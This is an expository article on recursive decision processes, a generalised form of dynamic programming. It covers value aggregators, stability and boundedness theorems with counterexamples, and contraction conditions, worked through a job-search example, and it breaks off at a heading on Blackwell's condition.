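# Recursive decision processes: dynamic programming with general value aggregators, and when optimal policies exist

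## What a recursive decision process consists of

In a sequential decision problem, a controller observes the state of a system in each period and chooses an action, which affects both the immediate reward and the state in the next period. Dynamic programming solves such problems with a Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which values a state by looking one period ahead. In the textbook version the controller takes an average of tomorrow's values, multiplies it by a discount factor below 1, adds today's reward and picks the action with the largest sum. A recursive decision process keeps the look ahead and drops the commitment to that particular sum:

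v(x) = max over a in Γ(x) of B(x, a, v)

The work lies in deciding what Γ, v and B may be.

### The definition

Thomas Sargent and John Stachurski, the economists who named the framework, give the finite version in QuantEcon's *Recursive Decision Processes*, a chapter of their online textbook (QuantEcon is an open project for computational economics). Start with a finite set X of states and a finite set of actions. A recursive decision process, or RDP, is a triple (Γ, V, B):

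- Γ, the feasible correspondence, gives for each state x a nonempty set Γ(x) of actions.
- V, the value space, is a set of functions from X to the real numbers.
- B, the value aggregator, returns a real number B(x, a, v) for every state x, every a in Γ(x) and every v in V.

A policy σ picks one action σ(x) from Γ(x) in each state. B has to satisfy two conditions.

The value aggregator B is monotone, meaning that if v and w are in V and v ≤ w in every state, then B(x, a, v) ≤ B(x, a, w) for every state x and every a in Γ(x).

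Consistency: if v is in V and σ is a policy, then the function x ↦ B(x, σ(x), v) is also in V.

The third argument of B is the whole function v, which assigns a number to each state, so B can average the values of future states, take their median or use only the worst. The triple has no separate components for rewards, discount factors or transition probabilities. If a problem has them, they are part of B.

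Monotonicity excludes any objective under which a future that is at least as good in every state could make the present worse. Some respectable objectives violate it, such as the mean of future value minus a multiple of its variance. The condition is otherwise undemanding. It imposes no restriction on two valuations when each is higher than the other in some state, and it allows B not to depend on v for some actions.

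Consistency ensures that the policy operator T_σ, which sends v to x ↦ B(x, σ(x), v), maps V into itself, so it can be applied repeatedly. Applying it twice gives the value of following σ for two periods and then receiving v, and the whole theory relies on repeating this. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and V holds the functions with values between 0 and 1. If v is 1 everywhere and today's reward is 1, the total is 1 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.9, which is outside the interval, so the triple is not an RDP. If V instead holds the functions with values in [0, 10], consistency holds, because the total is at most 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10.

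The definition includes V, rather than always using every function on X, partly because B may be undefined for some functions. A second chapter with the same title, QuantEcon's *Recursive Decision Processes* for infinite state spaces, has a savings problem in which a household raises future values to the power 1 − γ, averages them and raises the average to the power 1/(1 − γ). When γ is above 1, the exponent 1 − γ is negative, so a future value of zero would require dividing by zero. The chapter therefore assumes that utility lies between two positive constants and restricts V to functions with values between the same two constants. Consistency holds because B is a weighted average of current utility and another number in that interval.

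The other reason is that the choice of V can determine whether a policy has a lifetime value, which is by definition the unique fixed point of the policy's operator. Take a problem with one state, one action and B(x, a, v) = √v(x). If V holds all nonnegative values, the operator has two fixed points, 0 and 1, so the only policy has no lifetime value. If V holds only the positive values, 1 is the only fixed point and is therefore the policy's lifetime value. Both triples satisfy both conditions, and Γ and the formula for B are the same in both.

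### Four problems in this form

A Markov decision process (MDP) comes with a feasible correspondence, a reward r(x, a), a discount factor β between 0 and 1, and a probability P(x, a, x′) of moving from x to x′ under action a. To encode it, keep Γ, let V be all functions on X, and set

B(x, a, v) = r(x, a) + β Σ_x′ v(x′) P(x, a, x′).

Monotonicity holds because β and the probabilities are nonnegative, and consistency is trivial when V contains every real-valued function on the state space. Γ restricts the available actions even in simple cases. For example, a shop with room for K items and x in stock can order at most K − x more, so Γ(x) = {0, …, K − x}.

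When nothing is random, the RDP form is shorter than the MDP form. If someone has x slices of cake and leaves x′ for tomorrow, then Γ(x) = {x′ in X : x′ ≤ x} and B(x, x′, v) = u(x − x′) + βv(x′), where u is the pleasure of eating. The MDP form also needs a table of transition probabilities, whose entries are all 0 or 1.

Optimal stopping shows a larger saving. An unemployed worker receives a wage offer w each period. Accepting it means earning w for ever, which is worth w + βw + β²w + … = w/(1 − β). Declining brings unemployment pay c and a new offer w′ with probability P(w, w′). The state is the current offer, Γ(w) = {0, 1} with 1 for accepting, V is all functions on the set of wages, and

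B(w, a, v) = a · w/(1 − β) + (1 − a) · [c + β Σ_w′ v(w′) P(w, w′)].

Suppose offers are equally likely to be 10 or 20, c = 6, β = 0.9, and v is the value of always accepting, so v(10) = 100 and v(20) = 200. Then B(10, 1, v) = 100 and B(10, 0, v) = 6 + 0.9 · 150 = 141, so the worker does better by rejecting an offer of 10.

An MDP cannot end when the worker accepts an offer, because it always moves to a next state and adds β times that state's value. The usual fix makes the state a pair of employment status and wage, which turns a hundred wages into two hundred states, half of which the worker never leaves. In the RDP, the accepting branch of B is w/(1 − β), with no v term. QuantEcon encodes the sale of a firm in the same way, with the sale price in place of w/(1 − β).

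The third problem lets patience vary. Keep Γ and V from the MDP and replace the constant β by a nonnegative function:

B(x, a, v) = r(x, a) + Σ_x′ v(x′) β(x, a, x′) P(x, a, x′).

Economists use state-dependent discount factors when interest rates or households' patience fluctuate, and β(x, a, x′) may exceed 1 in some states. Monotonicity requires only that β be nonnegative. QuantEcon lists such models among those that no MDP can represent, which is too strong if one may add a state. When β(x, a, x′) never exceeds some b < 1, one can discount by the constant factor b, multiply each transition probability by β(x, a, x′)/b, and send the leftover probability to an absorbing state where the reward is always zero. The result is an ordinary MDP with the same values. This construction fails when discount factors exceed 1, because the rescaled probabilities can sum to more than one. An RDP can represent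 the model directly in both cases.

Sovereign default is the problem where Γ earns its place. A government has income y, which moves from y to y′ with probability Q(y, y′), and a bond position b, negative when it owes money. A flag d equals 1 while the country is in default. The state is (y, b, d). An action (n, k) chooses the bond position n to carry forward and whether to default (k = 1) or not (k = 0). Then:

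- if d = 0, Γ(y, b, 0) contains every pair (n, k);
- if d = 1, Γ(y, b, 1) = {(0, 1)}.

With fifty possible bond positions, a country in good standing has a hundred actions and a country in default has one. The maximum over a single action is no choice at all, so the same Bellman equation covers both situations. V is all functions on the state space. A country that repays buys n bonds at price q, which the model takes as given, and gets

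B((y, b, 0), (n, 0), v) = u(y + b − qn) + β Σ_y′ v(y′, n, 0) Q(y, y′).

A country that defaults, or that is already in default, consumes a reduced income h(y) < y. It regains access to credit with probability p, its debt wiped out:

B((y, b, d), (n, 1), v) = u(h(y)) + β Σ_y′ [p · v(y′, 0, 0) + (1 − p) · v(y′, 0, 1)] Q(y, y′).

The second formula does not depend on n, so fifty of the hundred actions are the same default under different labels. This is harmless, but it means the best action need not be unique. B must return a real number, so with logarithmic utility Γ must exclude every repayment that leaves consumption at zero or below. Γ still never becomes empty as long as h(y) is positive, because defaulting remains possible. This problem is linear in v with a constant β, so it is also an MDP, but in the RDP form the modeller does not have to write out a transition matrix over triples.

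### Time and risk inside the aggregator

Most aggregators in use do two jobs. A certainty equivalent R first reduces the uncertain future to a single number m, and a time aggregator A then joins m to the present:

B(x, a, v) = A(x, a, m), with m = R(x, a, v).

In an MDP, R is the expected value of v and A adds β times that to the reward. Each layer can change without the other. These are the standard time aggregators, with r short for r(x, a):

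| Time aggregator | A(x, a, m) | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | r + βm | the textbook case |
| Uzawa | r + b(x, a) · m, with b ≥ 0 | patience varies with state and action |
| Leontief | min{r, βm} | the worse of present and future sets the value |
| CES (constant elasticity of substitution) | (r^α + βm^α)^(1/α), with r > 0 | willingness to shift consumption over time becomes a parameter |

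For each certainty equivalent, the last two columns give its value for a coin toss between futures worth 1 and 9 and whether it is cash-invariant, meaning that adding c to every outcome adds exactly c to the result.

| Certainty equivalent | R(x, a, v) | Coin toss, 1 or 9 | Cash-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Σ v(x′) P(x, a, x′) | 5 | yes |
| Entropic, θ ≠ 0 | (1/θ) ln Σ exp(θv(x′)) P(x, a, x′) | 1.69 for θ = −1 | yes |
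| Quantile, level τ | smallest y such that v(x′) ≤ y with probability at least τ | 1 for τ = 0.5 | yes |
| Worst case | lowest expectation over a set of distributions | 3.4 if the chance of 9 may be anything from 0.3 to 0.5 | yes |
| Kreps–Porteus, γ ≠ 0 | (Σ v(x′)^γ P(x, a, x′))^(1/γ), with v > 0 | 4 for γ = 0.5 | no |

The Kreps–Porteus rule is the only one in the table that is not cash invariant. Adding 7 to both outcomes raises its result from 4 to about 11.66 instead of 11. It is a certainty equivalent only in the looser sense that it is monotone and returns c when the future is worth c for sure. The strict sense requires cash invariance, which the easiest stability proofs rely on later. Combining the Kreps–Porteus rule with the CES aggregator gives Epstein–Zin preferences, while the entropic rule with the additive aggregator gives risk-sensitive preferences.

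QuantEcon observes that every policy operator in its examples splits in this way. Such a split exists more generally when V is the set of all functions on X and B(x, a, ·) is continuous and strictly increasing on constant functions. Define A(x, a, m) as the value of B at the constant function m. For any other v, monotonicity puts B(x, a, v) between the values of B at the constants min v and max v, so exactly one constant m in that range gives the same result as v. That m is R(x, a, v), and the split is unique. For state-dependent discounting, this construction gives an Uzawa aggregator with b(x, a) = Σ β(x, a, x′) P(x, a, x′) and an expectation under the altered probabilities β(x, a, x′) P(x, a, x′)/b(x, a), which put more weight on the states the controller discounts least. The construction fails for the Leontief aggregator because raising m has no effect once βm exceeds r, so many values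 of m give the same result.

### Two meanings of "abstract"

The ideas behind recursive decision processes are older than the name. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on stochastic games, in which two opponents jointly control how a system moves between states, inspired the contraction argument that Eric Denardo developed into a general theory of dynamic programming in 1967. (A contraction is a map that shrinks the distance between any two valuations by at least a fixed proportion.) Dimitri Bertsekas credits a 1964 paper by Mitten with the first abstract setting for Bellman's problems, and he extended the approach from the 1970s on. The third edition of his book on the subject, *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, appeared in 2022.

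Bertsekas comes from control engineering and minimizes costs. In his lecture *Semicontractive Dynamic Programming*, H(x, u, J) plays the role of B(x, a, v) in an RDP, where u is the action and J is the cost function. T_μ is the operator of policy μ, and the Bellman operator, which sends J to the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, takes an infimum over actions. His lecture slides *Abstract Dynamic Programming* classify models by how their operators behave. Contractive models follow Denardo, monotone models do not require contraction, and in semicontractive models only some policies behave like contractions. Apart from the sign, this framework is close to the RDP, since both start from states, actions and a monotone one-step function, but the RDP definition also includes the value space.

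Sargent and Stachurski later used nearly the same phrase, "abstract dynamic program" (ADP), for a broader class. *Dynamic Programs on Partially Ordered Sets* (Stachurski and Sargent, 2023) defines a dynamic program as a family of operators, one per policy, acting on a partially ordered set. An ADP has no states or actions, and the elements of its set can be probability distributions or random functions as well as functions from states to numbers. Every RDP yields an ADP, with V under its pointwise order as the set and the T_σ as the operators. QuantEcon arranges the classes as MDPs ⊂ LDPs ⊂ RDPs ⊂ ADPs, with every inclusion strict. An LDP's aggregator is linear in v but may weight future states by something other than discounted probabilities, as in state-dependent discounting. Risk-sensitive preferences give an RDP that is not an LDP.

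For the last inclusion, consider the Q-factors of reinforcement learning, which assign a value q(x, a) to each state and action together. The operator for policy σ is

(S_σ q)(x, a) = r(x, a) + β Σ_x′ q(x′, σ(x′)) P(x, a, x′).

This formula depends on σ only through its choices in the next states x′, not its choice at x. The maximum in the Bellman equation is therefore inside the sum, whereas the RDP form v(x) = max B(x, a, v) has it outside. One can rearrange the problem to fit the RDP form, but QuantEcon points out that this may reduce smoothness and add dimensions. Later papers, including *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* (2026), use "abstract" in the wider sense. In *Dynamic Programming in Ordered Vector Space*, Stachurski and Peng (2025) take a middle course by keeping the family of operators but letting it act on spaces where one can also add and rescale, which yields sharper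 fixed-point results.

### When the aggregator is the only primitive

A separate line of work in economics starts from the time aggregator alone. In *On Aggregators and Dynamic Programming*, Bich, Drugeon and Morhaim (2015) define it as a function A(z, v) that combines an action z today with a single number v for the future. Their model is a triple (A, Γ, Ω), where Γ(x) is the set of states reachable from x (not the set of actions, as in an RDP) and Ω(x, y) is the set of actions available on the way from x to y. The model is deterministic, so it needs no certainty equivalent. If the values stay finite, it becomes an RDP when we define an action as a pair (y, z) and set B(x, (y, z), v) = A(z, v(y)). One reason they give for starting from the aggregator is that it is simpler to ask people to rank pairs of a present action and a future payoff than to rank infinite sequences of actions.

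The two approaches define the value of a plan differently. In an RDP it is a fixed point. Bich and colleagues compute the payoff over T periods with a terminal value of 0 and let T grow. The results often agree, but not always. For the aggregator √v, the limit starting from 0 is 0, whereas the RDP that admits only positive values gives 1. In their own example, the limit exists but there is no fixed point. Let A(z, v) = v/2 + 1/2 − z² when v < 1 and A(z, v) = v + 1 − z² otherwise, and consider the plan with z = 0 in every period. Starting from 0, the payoffs are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, converging to 1. But A(0, 1) = 2, so 1 is not a fixed point, and neither is any other real number. With a terminal value of 1, the payoffs would go to infinity.

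The jump at v = 1 causes the failure. Bich and colleagues show that the limit-based value function solves the Bellman equation if A is nondecreasing in v, maps infinite future values to infinite values, and is uniformly continuous in v, so that a small change in future value has a uniformly small effect on today's value. The definition of an RDP does not require continuity. When V is the set of all real numbers, this example satisfies both monotonicity and consistency, so it is an RDP even though the policy "always choose 0" has no lifetime value.

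## When an optimal policy exists: the stability theorem

In Bich and colleagues' example, the policy "always choose 0" has no lifetime value, so it cannot be ranked against other policies. An RDP is well-posed when every policy σ has a unique lifetime value, meaning that T_σ has exactly one fixed point v_σ in V. QuantEcon treats well-posedness as the minimum assumption for discussing optimal policies.

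With finitely many states and actions there are finitely many policies, so a well-posed RDP always has a value function:

v*(x) = max over all policies σ of v_σ(x).

The maximum is over policies separately in each state, so one policy may attain it in state x and a different one in state y. An optimal policy has to attain it in every state. So v* is easy to obtain, and the hard part is to show that a single policy attains it.

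Take the unemployed worker from the previous section, who receives offers of 10 or 20 with equal probability, gets 6 while unemployed and discounts by 0.9. Accepting is worth 100 or 200. There are four policies:

| Policy | Lifetime value at an offer of 10 | Lifetime value at an offer of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject both | 60 | 60 |
| Accept only 10 | 100 | 92.7 |
| Accept both | 100 | 200 |
| Accept only 20 | 174.5 | 200 |

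The figure 174.5 solves v = 6 + 0.9 · (½v + ½ · 200). "Accept only 20" has the highest number in both columns, so it is optimal. The definition of v* does not guarantee that any row is highest in every column, and some well-posed problems have no such row.

### Global stability and order stability

An RDP is globally stable when it is well-posed and, for every policy σ and every v in V, the sequence T_σ v, T_σ² v, … converges to v_σ. Here T_σ^k v is the value of following σ for k periods and then receiving v, so under global stability the effect of the terminal valuation v vanishes as the horizon k grows.

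Order stability uses inequalities instead of limits. For each policy σ, with its unique fixed point v_σ, it requires two things:

- upward stability: if v ≤ T_σ v, then v ≤ v_σ;
- downward stability: if T_σ v ≤ v, then v_σ ≤ v.

Stachurski and Zhang (2026) explain in *Isomorphic Dynamic Programs* why one should expect this. If v ≤ T_σ v, then following σ for one period before receiving v is at least as good as receiving v now. The problem looks the same in every period, so following σ for ever, which has value v_σ, should also be at least as good.

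This expectation holds under global stability. If v ≤ T_σ v, then applying T_σ repeatedly gives v ≤ T_σ v ≤ T_σ² v ≤ ⋯, because B is monotone. Every term of this sequence is at least v, so its limit, which is v_σ by global stability, is too. The same steps with the inequalities reversed give downward stability. A problem can be order stable without being globally stable, and an example below shows what such a problem lacks.

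### What the theorem states

The Bellman operator T sends a valuation v to the function x ↦ max over a in Γ(x) of B(x, a, v). A policy is greedy for v if it picks an action that attains this maximum in every state.

The result that QuantEcon calls the most important optimality result in its book concerns RDPs with finitely many states and actions. If such an RDP is globally stable, then:

- v* lies in V and is the only solution there to the Bellman equation v = Tv;
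- Bellman's principle of optimality holds, so a policy is optimal exactly when it is greedy for v*;
- at least one optimal policy exists;
- Howard policy iteration finds an optimal policy in finitely many steps;
- optimistic policy iteration produces valuations that converge to v* and, from some step on, only optimal policies.

Howard policy iteration, which Ronald Howard introduced for Markov decision processes in 1960, computes the lifetime value of the current policy, switches to a policy that is greedy for that value, and repeats until the value stops changing. Optimistic policy iteration saves effort by only approximating the lifetime value. It takes a policy σ that is greedy for the current valuation v and replaces v with T_σ^m v for some fixed m. With m = 1 this is value function iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman operator T.

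The hypothesis places conditions only on the policy operators, not on T. This is convenient because T contains a maximization and the policy operators do not. In a Markov decision process, for instance, T_σ v is a reward plus a linear function of v, so one can find v_σ by solving a system of linear equations. However, the condition has to hold for every policy, and twenty states with two actions each give 1,048,576 policies. In practice, a single property of B, such as a common discount factor below 1, usually guarantees the condition for all of them.

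### The proof

Start with any policy σ and let τ be greedy for v_σ. Then

v_σ = T_σ v_σ ≤ T v_σ = T_τ v_σ.

The first equality holds because v_σ is a fixed point, the inequality because T uses the best action in each state, and the last equality because τ is greedy. So v_σ ≤ T_τ v_σ, and upward stability of T_τ gives v_σ ≤ v_τ. Switching to the greedy policy therefore never lowers lifetime value in any state.

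The worker's problem shows the size of the gains. Suppose the worker begins by rejecting everything, which is worth 60 at either offer. If the future is worth 60, accepting is better at both offers, so the next policy accepts both and is worth 100 at an offer of 10 and 200 at an offer of 20. Under these values, rejecting an offer of 10 is worth the 141 found in the previous section, which is more than 100, so the worker switches to accepting only 20. At an offer of 10, that policy is worth 174.5, which is more than 141 because the earlier figure assumes that the worker rejects a 10 once and then accepts any offer. With 174.5 and 200 as the new values, rejecting is worth 174.5 at either offer, so the greedy policy is again to accept only 20, and the procedure stops.

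It has to stop in general as well. As long as the value changes, it rises in at least one state and falls in none, so no earlier value can come back. There are only finitely many policies, so at some point the new policy τ has the same lifetime value as the old policy σ. Call this common value w. Then

Tw = T v_σ = T_τ v_σ = T_τ v_τ = v_τ = w,

and w solves the Bellman equation. Proofs based on contraction get this solution by applying a fixed-point theorem to T. Here it comes from counting policies.

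It remains to show that no policy has a lifetime value above w in any state. Let ρ be any policy. Since T uses the best action in each state, T_ρ w ≤ Tw = w, and downward stability of T_ρ gives v_ρ ≤ w. Since w is also the lifetime value of τ, w = v* and τ is optimal.

The Bellman equation has no other solution in V. If Tu = u, let σ be greedy for u, so that T_σ u = Tu = u. The operator T_σ has only one fixed point, so u = v_σ, which makes u a lifetime value. Every lifetime value also lies below u, by the same argument used for w, so u = v*.

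Bellman's principle, that a policy is optimal exactly when it is greedy for v*, now follows. A policy σ is optimal when v_σ = v*, which means that v* is the fixed point of T_σ, or T_σ v* = v*. Since v* = Tv*, this is the same as T_σ v* = Tv*, which is the definition of σ being greedy for v*.

The proof used upward stability only to find a solution to the Bellman equation. Stachurski and Sargent therefore prove separately that if T has a fixed point, then well-posedness, downward stability and the existence of greedy policies are enough for an optimal policy, uniqueness and Bellman's principle, even when there are infinitely many policies. They also prove the finite version, including the claim about Howard policy iteration, under order stability alone. Only optimistic policy iteration needs the stronger assumption of global stability.

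It also doesn't matter whether the controller maximizes values or minimizes costs. Reversing the order on V turns one problem into the other and swaps upward and downward stability, so an order stable problem stays order stable. *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* states all its results for costs and uses this reversal to cover rewards.

### Why the approximate algorithm also works

Let v₀ be the lifetime value of some policy, and let σ be an optimal policy. Since T_σ v ≤ Tv for every v, and since v₀ ≤ v*, k rounds of value function iteration satisfy

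T_σ^k v₀ ≤ T^k v₀ ≤ v*.

Global stability makes the left-hand side converge to v_σ = v*, so the middle term must converge to v* too. For larger m, Stachurski and Sargent show that the optimistic valuations are always at least as large as the value function iterates. They also never exceed v*, so they converge to it too.

The policies become optimal before the values become exact. Measure the distance between two functions by their largest gap in any state. Because there are finitely many policies, there is some e > 0 such that the lifetime value of every non-optimal policy is at least e from v*. Suppose the current valuation v is less than e from v*, and let σ be greedy for v. Every valuation in the sequence satisfies v ≤ Tv, and Tv = T_σ v because σ is greedy, so upward stability gives v ≤ v_σ ≤ v*. Then v_σ is also less than e from v*, so σ is optimal.

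In the worker's problem, value function iteration from 60 takes the value at an offer of 10 to 100, 141, 159.5, 167.8, and so on towards 174.5. The greedy policy is already "accept only 20" when this value is 100. With m = 2, the value goes straight from 100 to 159.5.

The theorem gives no rule for when to stop, because e is unknown until the problem is solved. Contraction conditions do provide a stopping rule. Howard policy iteration does not need one, since a repeated value shows that the solution has been found, but each step requires an exact lifetime value. For a nonlinear aggregator there may be no formula for that value, and it must then be approximated by applying T_σ many times, which is optimistic policy iteration with a large m.

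### Two well-posed problems where the conclusions fail

Well-posedness alone does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Consider a problem with two states, and let V contain every function on them. State 1 has a single action, with value 2v(1) + v(2). In state 2 the controller takes a payoff of 1 or 2 and the problem ends, so B equals that payoff for every v. The state and action sets are finite, and B is monotone because both coefficients are positive. A lifetime value must satisfy v(1) = 2v(1) + v(2), so v(1) = −v(2). Writing a valuation as the pair (v(1), v(2)), the policy "take 1" is worth (−1, 1) and the policy "take 2" is worth (−2, 2).

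Each policy has exactly one lifetime value, but neither policy is best in both states, so there is no optimal policy. The value function v* is (−1, 2), which neither policy attains. (Stachurski and Sargent use the term "value function" only when one lifetime value is highest in every state, so by their definition this problem has none.) The Bellman equation still has exactly one solution, (−2, 2), but it is not v*. Howard policy iteration started at "take 1" switches to "take 2" and stops there, lowering the value in state 1 from −1 to −2.

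Oddly, a bigger payoff in state 2 lowers the lifetime value of state 1, although the value of the only action in state 1 increases with v(2). This happens because order stability fails. Under the policy "take 1", the policy operator maps the valuation (0, 1) to (1, 1), which is at least as high in both states. Upward stability would require (0, 1) ≤ (−1, 1), where (−1, 1) is the policy's fixed point, and this is false. Further applications take the value in state 1 to 3, 7 and 15, away from the fixed point. Starting from −2 instead gives −3, −5 and −9. The number −1 solves the equation for a lifetime value, but no finite-horizon payoff approaches it unless the terminal value is already −1.

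Stachurski and Sargent warn that replacing exact value functions with approximations, as most large applications do, can turn a well-behaved Markov decision process into a problem in which no single policy is best from every starting state.

The second problem has one state and two actions, with B = r + 2v and r equal to −1 or −3. The lifetime values solve v = r + 2v, so they are 1 for r = −1 and 3 for r = −3. This time an optimal policy exists, which is to choose r = −3, and v* = 3. But the Bellman equation is v = max{−1 + 2v, −3 + 2v} = −1 + 2v, and its only solution is 1, the value of the worse policy. At v* = 3 the greedy action is r = −1, which gives −1 + 6 = 5, while r = −3 gives 3. Bellman's principle therefore fails in both directions, because the greedy policy is not optimal and the optimal policy is not greedy. Stachurski and Sargent prove that when an optimal policy exists, Bellman's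 principle holds exactly when v* solves the Bellman equation. Here it does not, since Tv* = 5.

The proof fails here at the step that uses downward stability. Let ρ be the policy with r = −3. The solution w = 1 satisfies T_ρ w = −3 + 2 = −1 ≤ 1, so downward stability would imply that the lifetime value of ρ is at most 1, but it is 3. Howard policy iteration started at r = −1 returns 1 immediately, with no sign of an error. A unique solution to the Bellman equation is therefore no evidence that it is the value function, unless one has first checked that the policy operators are stable.

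### Bounded problems

In both examples V contains all functions on the state space. If V is instead an order interval [v₁, v₂], the set of all functions that lie between v₁ and v₂ in every state, then every well-posed RDP on V is order stable.

To see why, let v_σ be the only fixed point of T_σ and suppose T_σ v ≤ v. If u lies between v₁ and v, then T_σ u ≤ T_σ v ≤ v by monotonicity, and T_σ u ≥ v₁ because T_σ maps V into itself. So T_σ maps [v₁, v] into itself. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which does not require continuity, T_σ has a fixed point in this interval, namely the pointwise supremum of all u in [v₁, v] with u ≤ T_σ u. Since v_σ is the only fixed point, it lies in [v₁, v], so v_σ ≤ v. The same argument on [v, v₂] gives upward stability. Stachurski and Sargent extend the result to any value space that has a least and a greatest element and in which every totally ordered subset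 has a supremum.

Neither counterexample can be posed on an order interval, because no interval satisfies the consistency condition. In the one-state problem, the operator v ↦ −1 + 2v maps an interval [p, q] into itself only if p ≥ 1 and q ≤ 1, while v ↦ −3 + 2v does so only if p ≥ 3 and q ≤ 3. No interval satisfies the conditions for both operators. In the two-state problem, consistency would require every valuation of state 1 to be at least −1 and at most −2.

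QuantEcon turns this into a second theorem, which replaces stability by boundedness. An RDP is bounded if V is convex and contains two functions v₁ ≤ v₂ such that

v₁(x) ≤ B(x, a, v₁) and B(x, a, v₂) ≤ v₂(x)

for every state x and every feasible action a. If a finite RDP is well-posed and bounded, then all the conclusions of the stability theorem hold except the one about optimistic policy iteration. The inequalities ensure that every T_σ maps [v₁, v₂] into itself, so every lifetime value lies in that interval, and one can discard the rest of V without losing anything. For the worker the constants 60 and 200 will do: rejecting is worth 6 + 0.9 · 60 = 60 when the future is worth 60 and 186 when it is worth 200, and accepting is worth 100 or 200 in either case.

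The argument uses every function between v₁ and v₂, so V must contain all of them, and convexity does not ensure this. For example, the constant functions on two states form a convex set that contains 0 and 1 but not the function equal to 0 in one state and 1 in the other. The condition holds when V consists of all functions on the state space, or of all positive ones.

Boundedness also handles some problems without discounting. Suppose a driver pays a toll on each road in a network and wants to reach a destination d as cheaply as possible. The only cycle is a free loop at d, so every route ends there. Let C(x) be the cost of the most expensive route from x, and let V be the set of functions between 0 and C. Because C(d) = 0, every v in V has v(d) = 0, and the cost of each policy follows by working backwards from d. If V contained all functions, any number would solve the equation at d, v(d)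 = v(d), and the RDP would not be well-posed.

The second theorem leaves out optimistic policy iteration, and a variant of the example by Bich and colleagues, with one state and V equal to the real line, shows why. The action "stop" is worth 0. The action "go on" is worth v/2 + 1/2 if v is below 1, and v/2 + 1 otherwise. The lifetime values are 0 and 2, and the problem is bounded, with v₁ = 0 and v₂ = 4. Howard policy iteration started at "stop" moves to "go on", reaches the value 2 and finishes. Value function iteration started at 0 picks the right action at every step, but its values climb towards 1, as in the original example, and never reach the jump there. It therefore does not converge to v* = 2. The problem is order stable but not globally stable.

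Such a gap requires a discontinuity. If V is an order interval and B is continuous in v, then applying T_σ repeatedly to v₁ gives an increasing sequence and applying it to v₂ gives a decreasing one. By continuity both limits are fixed points, so both equal v_σ. The iterates from any other starting point lie between these two sequences, so they also converge to v_σ. Continuity is not necessary for convergence, though. *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* has an example on the interval [0, 1] in which the policy operator sends 0 to 1/2 and every other number to 1. This operator is discontinuous at 0, yet two applications take any starting point to the fixed point 1.

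### Policies that change over time or randomize

A policy in an RDP uses the same rule in every period. One might hope to do better by following σ₀ today, σ₁ tomorrow and so on. If the controller receives v after k periods, this plan is worth

T_σ₀ T_σ₁ ⋯ T_σₖ₋₁ v.

QuantEcon defines the lifetime value of a changing plan as the limit superior of such products (the largest number they keep returning to or approaching), provided it is finite and does not depend on v. It writes the operators in the opposite order, with the newest policy on the outside, but the same bound holds for both orders. Replacing each policy operator with T can only raise the result, so the product is at most T^k v. Since the limit superior does not depend on v, we can take v to be the lifetime value of some policy. Then T^k v ≤ v* for every k, so the plan's lifetime value is at most v*.

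Without stability this argument fails, and a controller who changes policy over time can do better than every fixed policy. In the one-state problem with r equal to −1 or −3, the best fixed policy is worth 3. Choosing r = −1 today and r = −3 from tomorrow on gives −1 + 2 · 3 = 5. Choosing r = −1 for two periods before switching gives −1 + 2 · 5 = 9, and delaying the switch further raises the value without limit. The bound in the stable case relies on Tv* ≤ v*, but here Tv* = 5 and v* = 3.

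Randomizing does not help either. A mixed strategy φ gives each state x a probability distribution φ_x over the feasible actions, and the usual policy operator for it averages the aggregator:

(T_φ v)(x) = Σ_a φ_x(a) B(x, a, v).

If V is convex, T_φ maps V into itself, and T_φ v ≤ Tv because an average never exceeds a maximum. Let u be a fixed point of T_φ and let σ be an ordinary policy that is greedy for u. Then u = T_φ u ≤ Tu = T_σ u, so upward stability gives u ≤ v_σ, and v_σ ≤ v*. This argument needs only order stability of the ordinary policies. Ensuring that every mixed strategy has exactly one lifetime value requires a further condition, and contraction is sufficient.

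The formula for T_φ values a lottery over actions by averaging B, and with worst-case objectives this choice matters. Suppose the controller considers two models possible. Action a yields 1 under one model and 0 under the other, and action b yields the reverse. Each action has a worst case of 0, so averaging B over a fair coin toss between them also gives 0. But if the controller evaluates the coin toss as a whole, the expected payoff is ½ under either model, so the worst case is ½. To allow this valuation in an RDP, the lotteries themselves must be elements of Γ(x), which then becomes infinite.

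## Conditions based on contraction

The stability theorem requires every policy operator to be stable. A condition on B can guarantee this for all of them at once, and one can test it separately at each state and action. Twenty states with two actions each require forty tests.

Write ‖v − w‖ for the largest gap between v and w in any state. An RDP is contracting if there is a number β below 1, its modulus, such that

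|B(x, a, v) − B(x, a, w)| ≤ β ‖v − w‖

for every state x, every a in Γ(x), and all v and w in V. With β = 0.9, two valuations of the future that never differ by more than 10 give values today that never differ by more than 9, whatever the action.

In a Markov decision process, the modulus is the discount factor, because the reward cancels in the difference between the values computed from two value functions, and the average gap between those functions cannot exceed the largest gap. The unemployed worker's problem has modulus 0.9 because rejecting an offer discounts future value by 0.9, and the value of accepting one does not depend on v.

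### From the aggregator to the operators

For a policy σ, setting a = σ(x) in the definition shows that T_σ v and T_σ w differ by at most β‖v − w‖ in any state, so T_σ is a contraction with modulus β.

The Bellman operator contracts at the same rate. Fix a state x, suppose that (Tv)(x) is at least (Tw)(x), and let a be an action that attains the maximum for v. This action is also available under w, though it may not be the best one there, so

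(Tv)(x) − (Tw)(x) ≤ B(x, a, v) − B(x, a, w) ≤ β ‖v − w‖.

If (Tw)(x) is the larger number, the same argument works with v and w exchanged.

Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that each operator has exactly one fixed point and that its iterates converge to that point from every starting point, provided that V is closed, meaning that V contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The distance between the iterates T_σᵏ v and T_σᵏ⁺¹ v is at most βᵏ‖T_σ v − v‖. These distances have a finite sum, so the iterates converge to some function, but this function is guaranteed to lie in V only because V is closed.

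Suppose there is one state and one action, B(x, a, v) = v(x)/2, and V is the set of positive numbers. The modulus is ½, but the iterates converge to 0, which is outside V, so the only policy has no lifetime value. Adding 0 makes V closed and gives the policy lifetime value 0. (For the aggregator √v in the first section, adding 0 instead created a second fixed point.) The set of all functions on the states and every order interval are closed, but the set of all strictly positive functions is not.

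A contracting RDP on a closed V is therefore globally stable, and the whole stability theorem applies to it.

### Blackwell's condition

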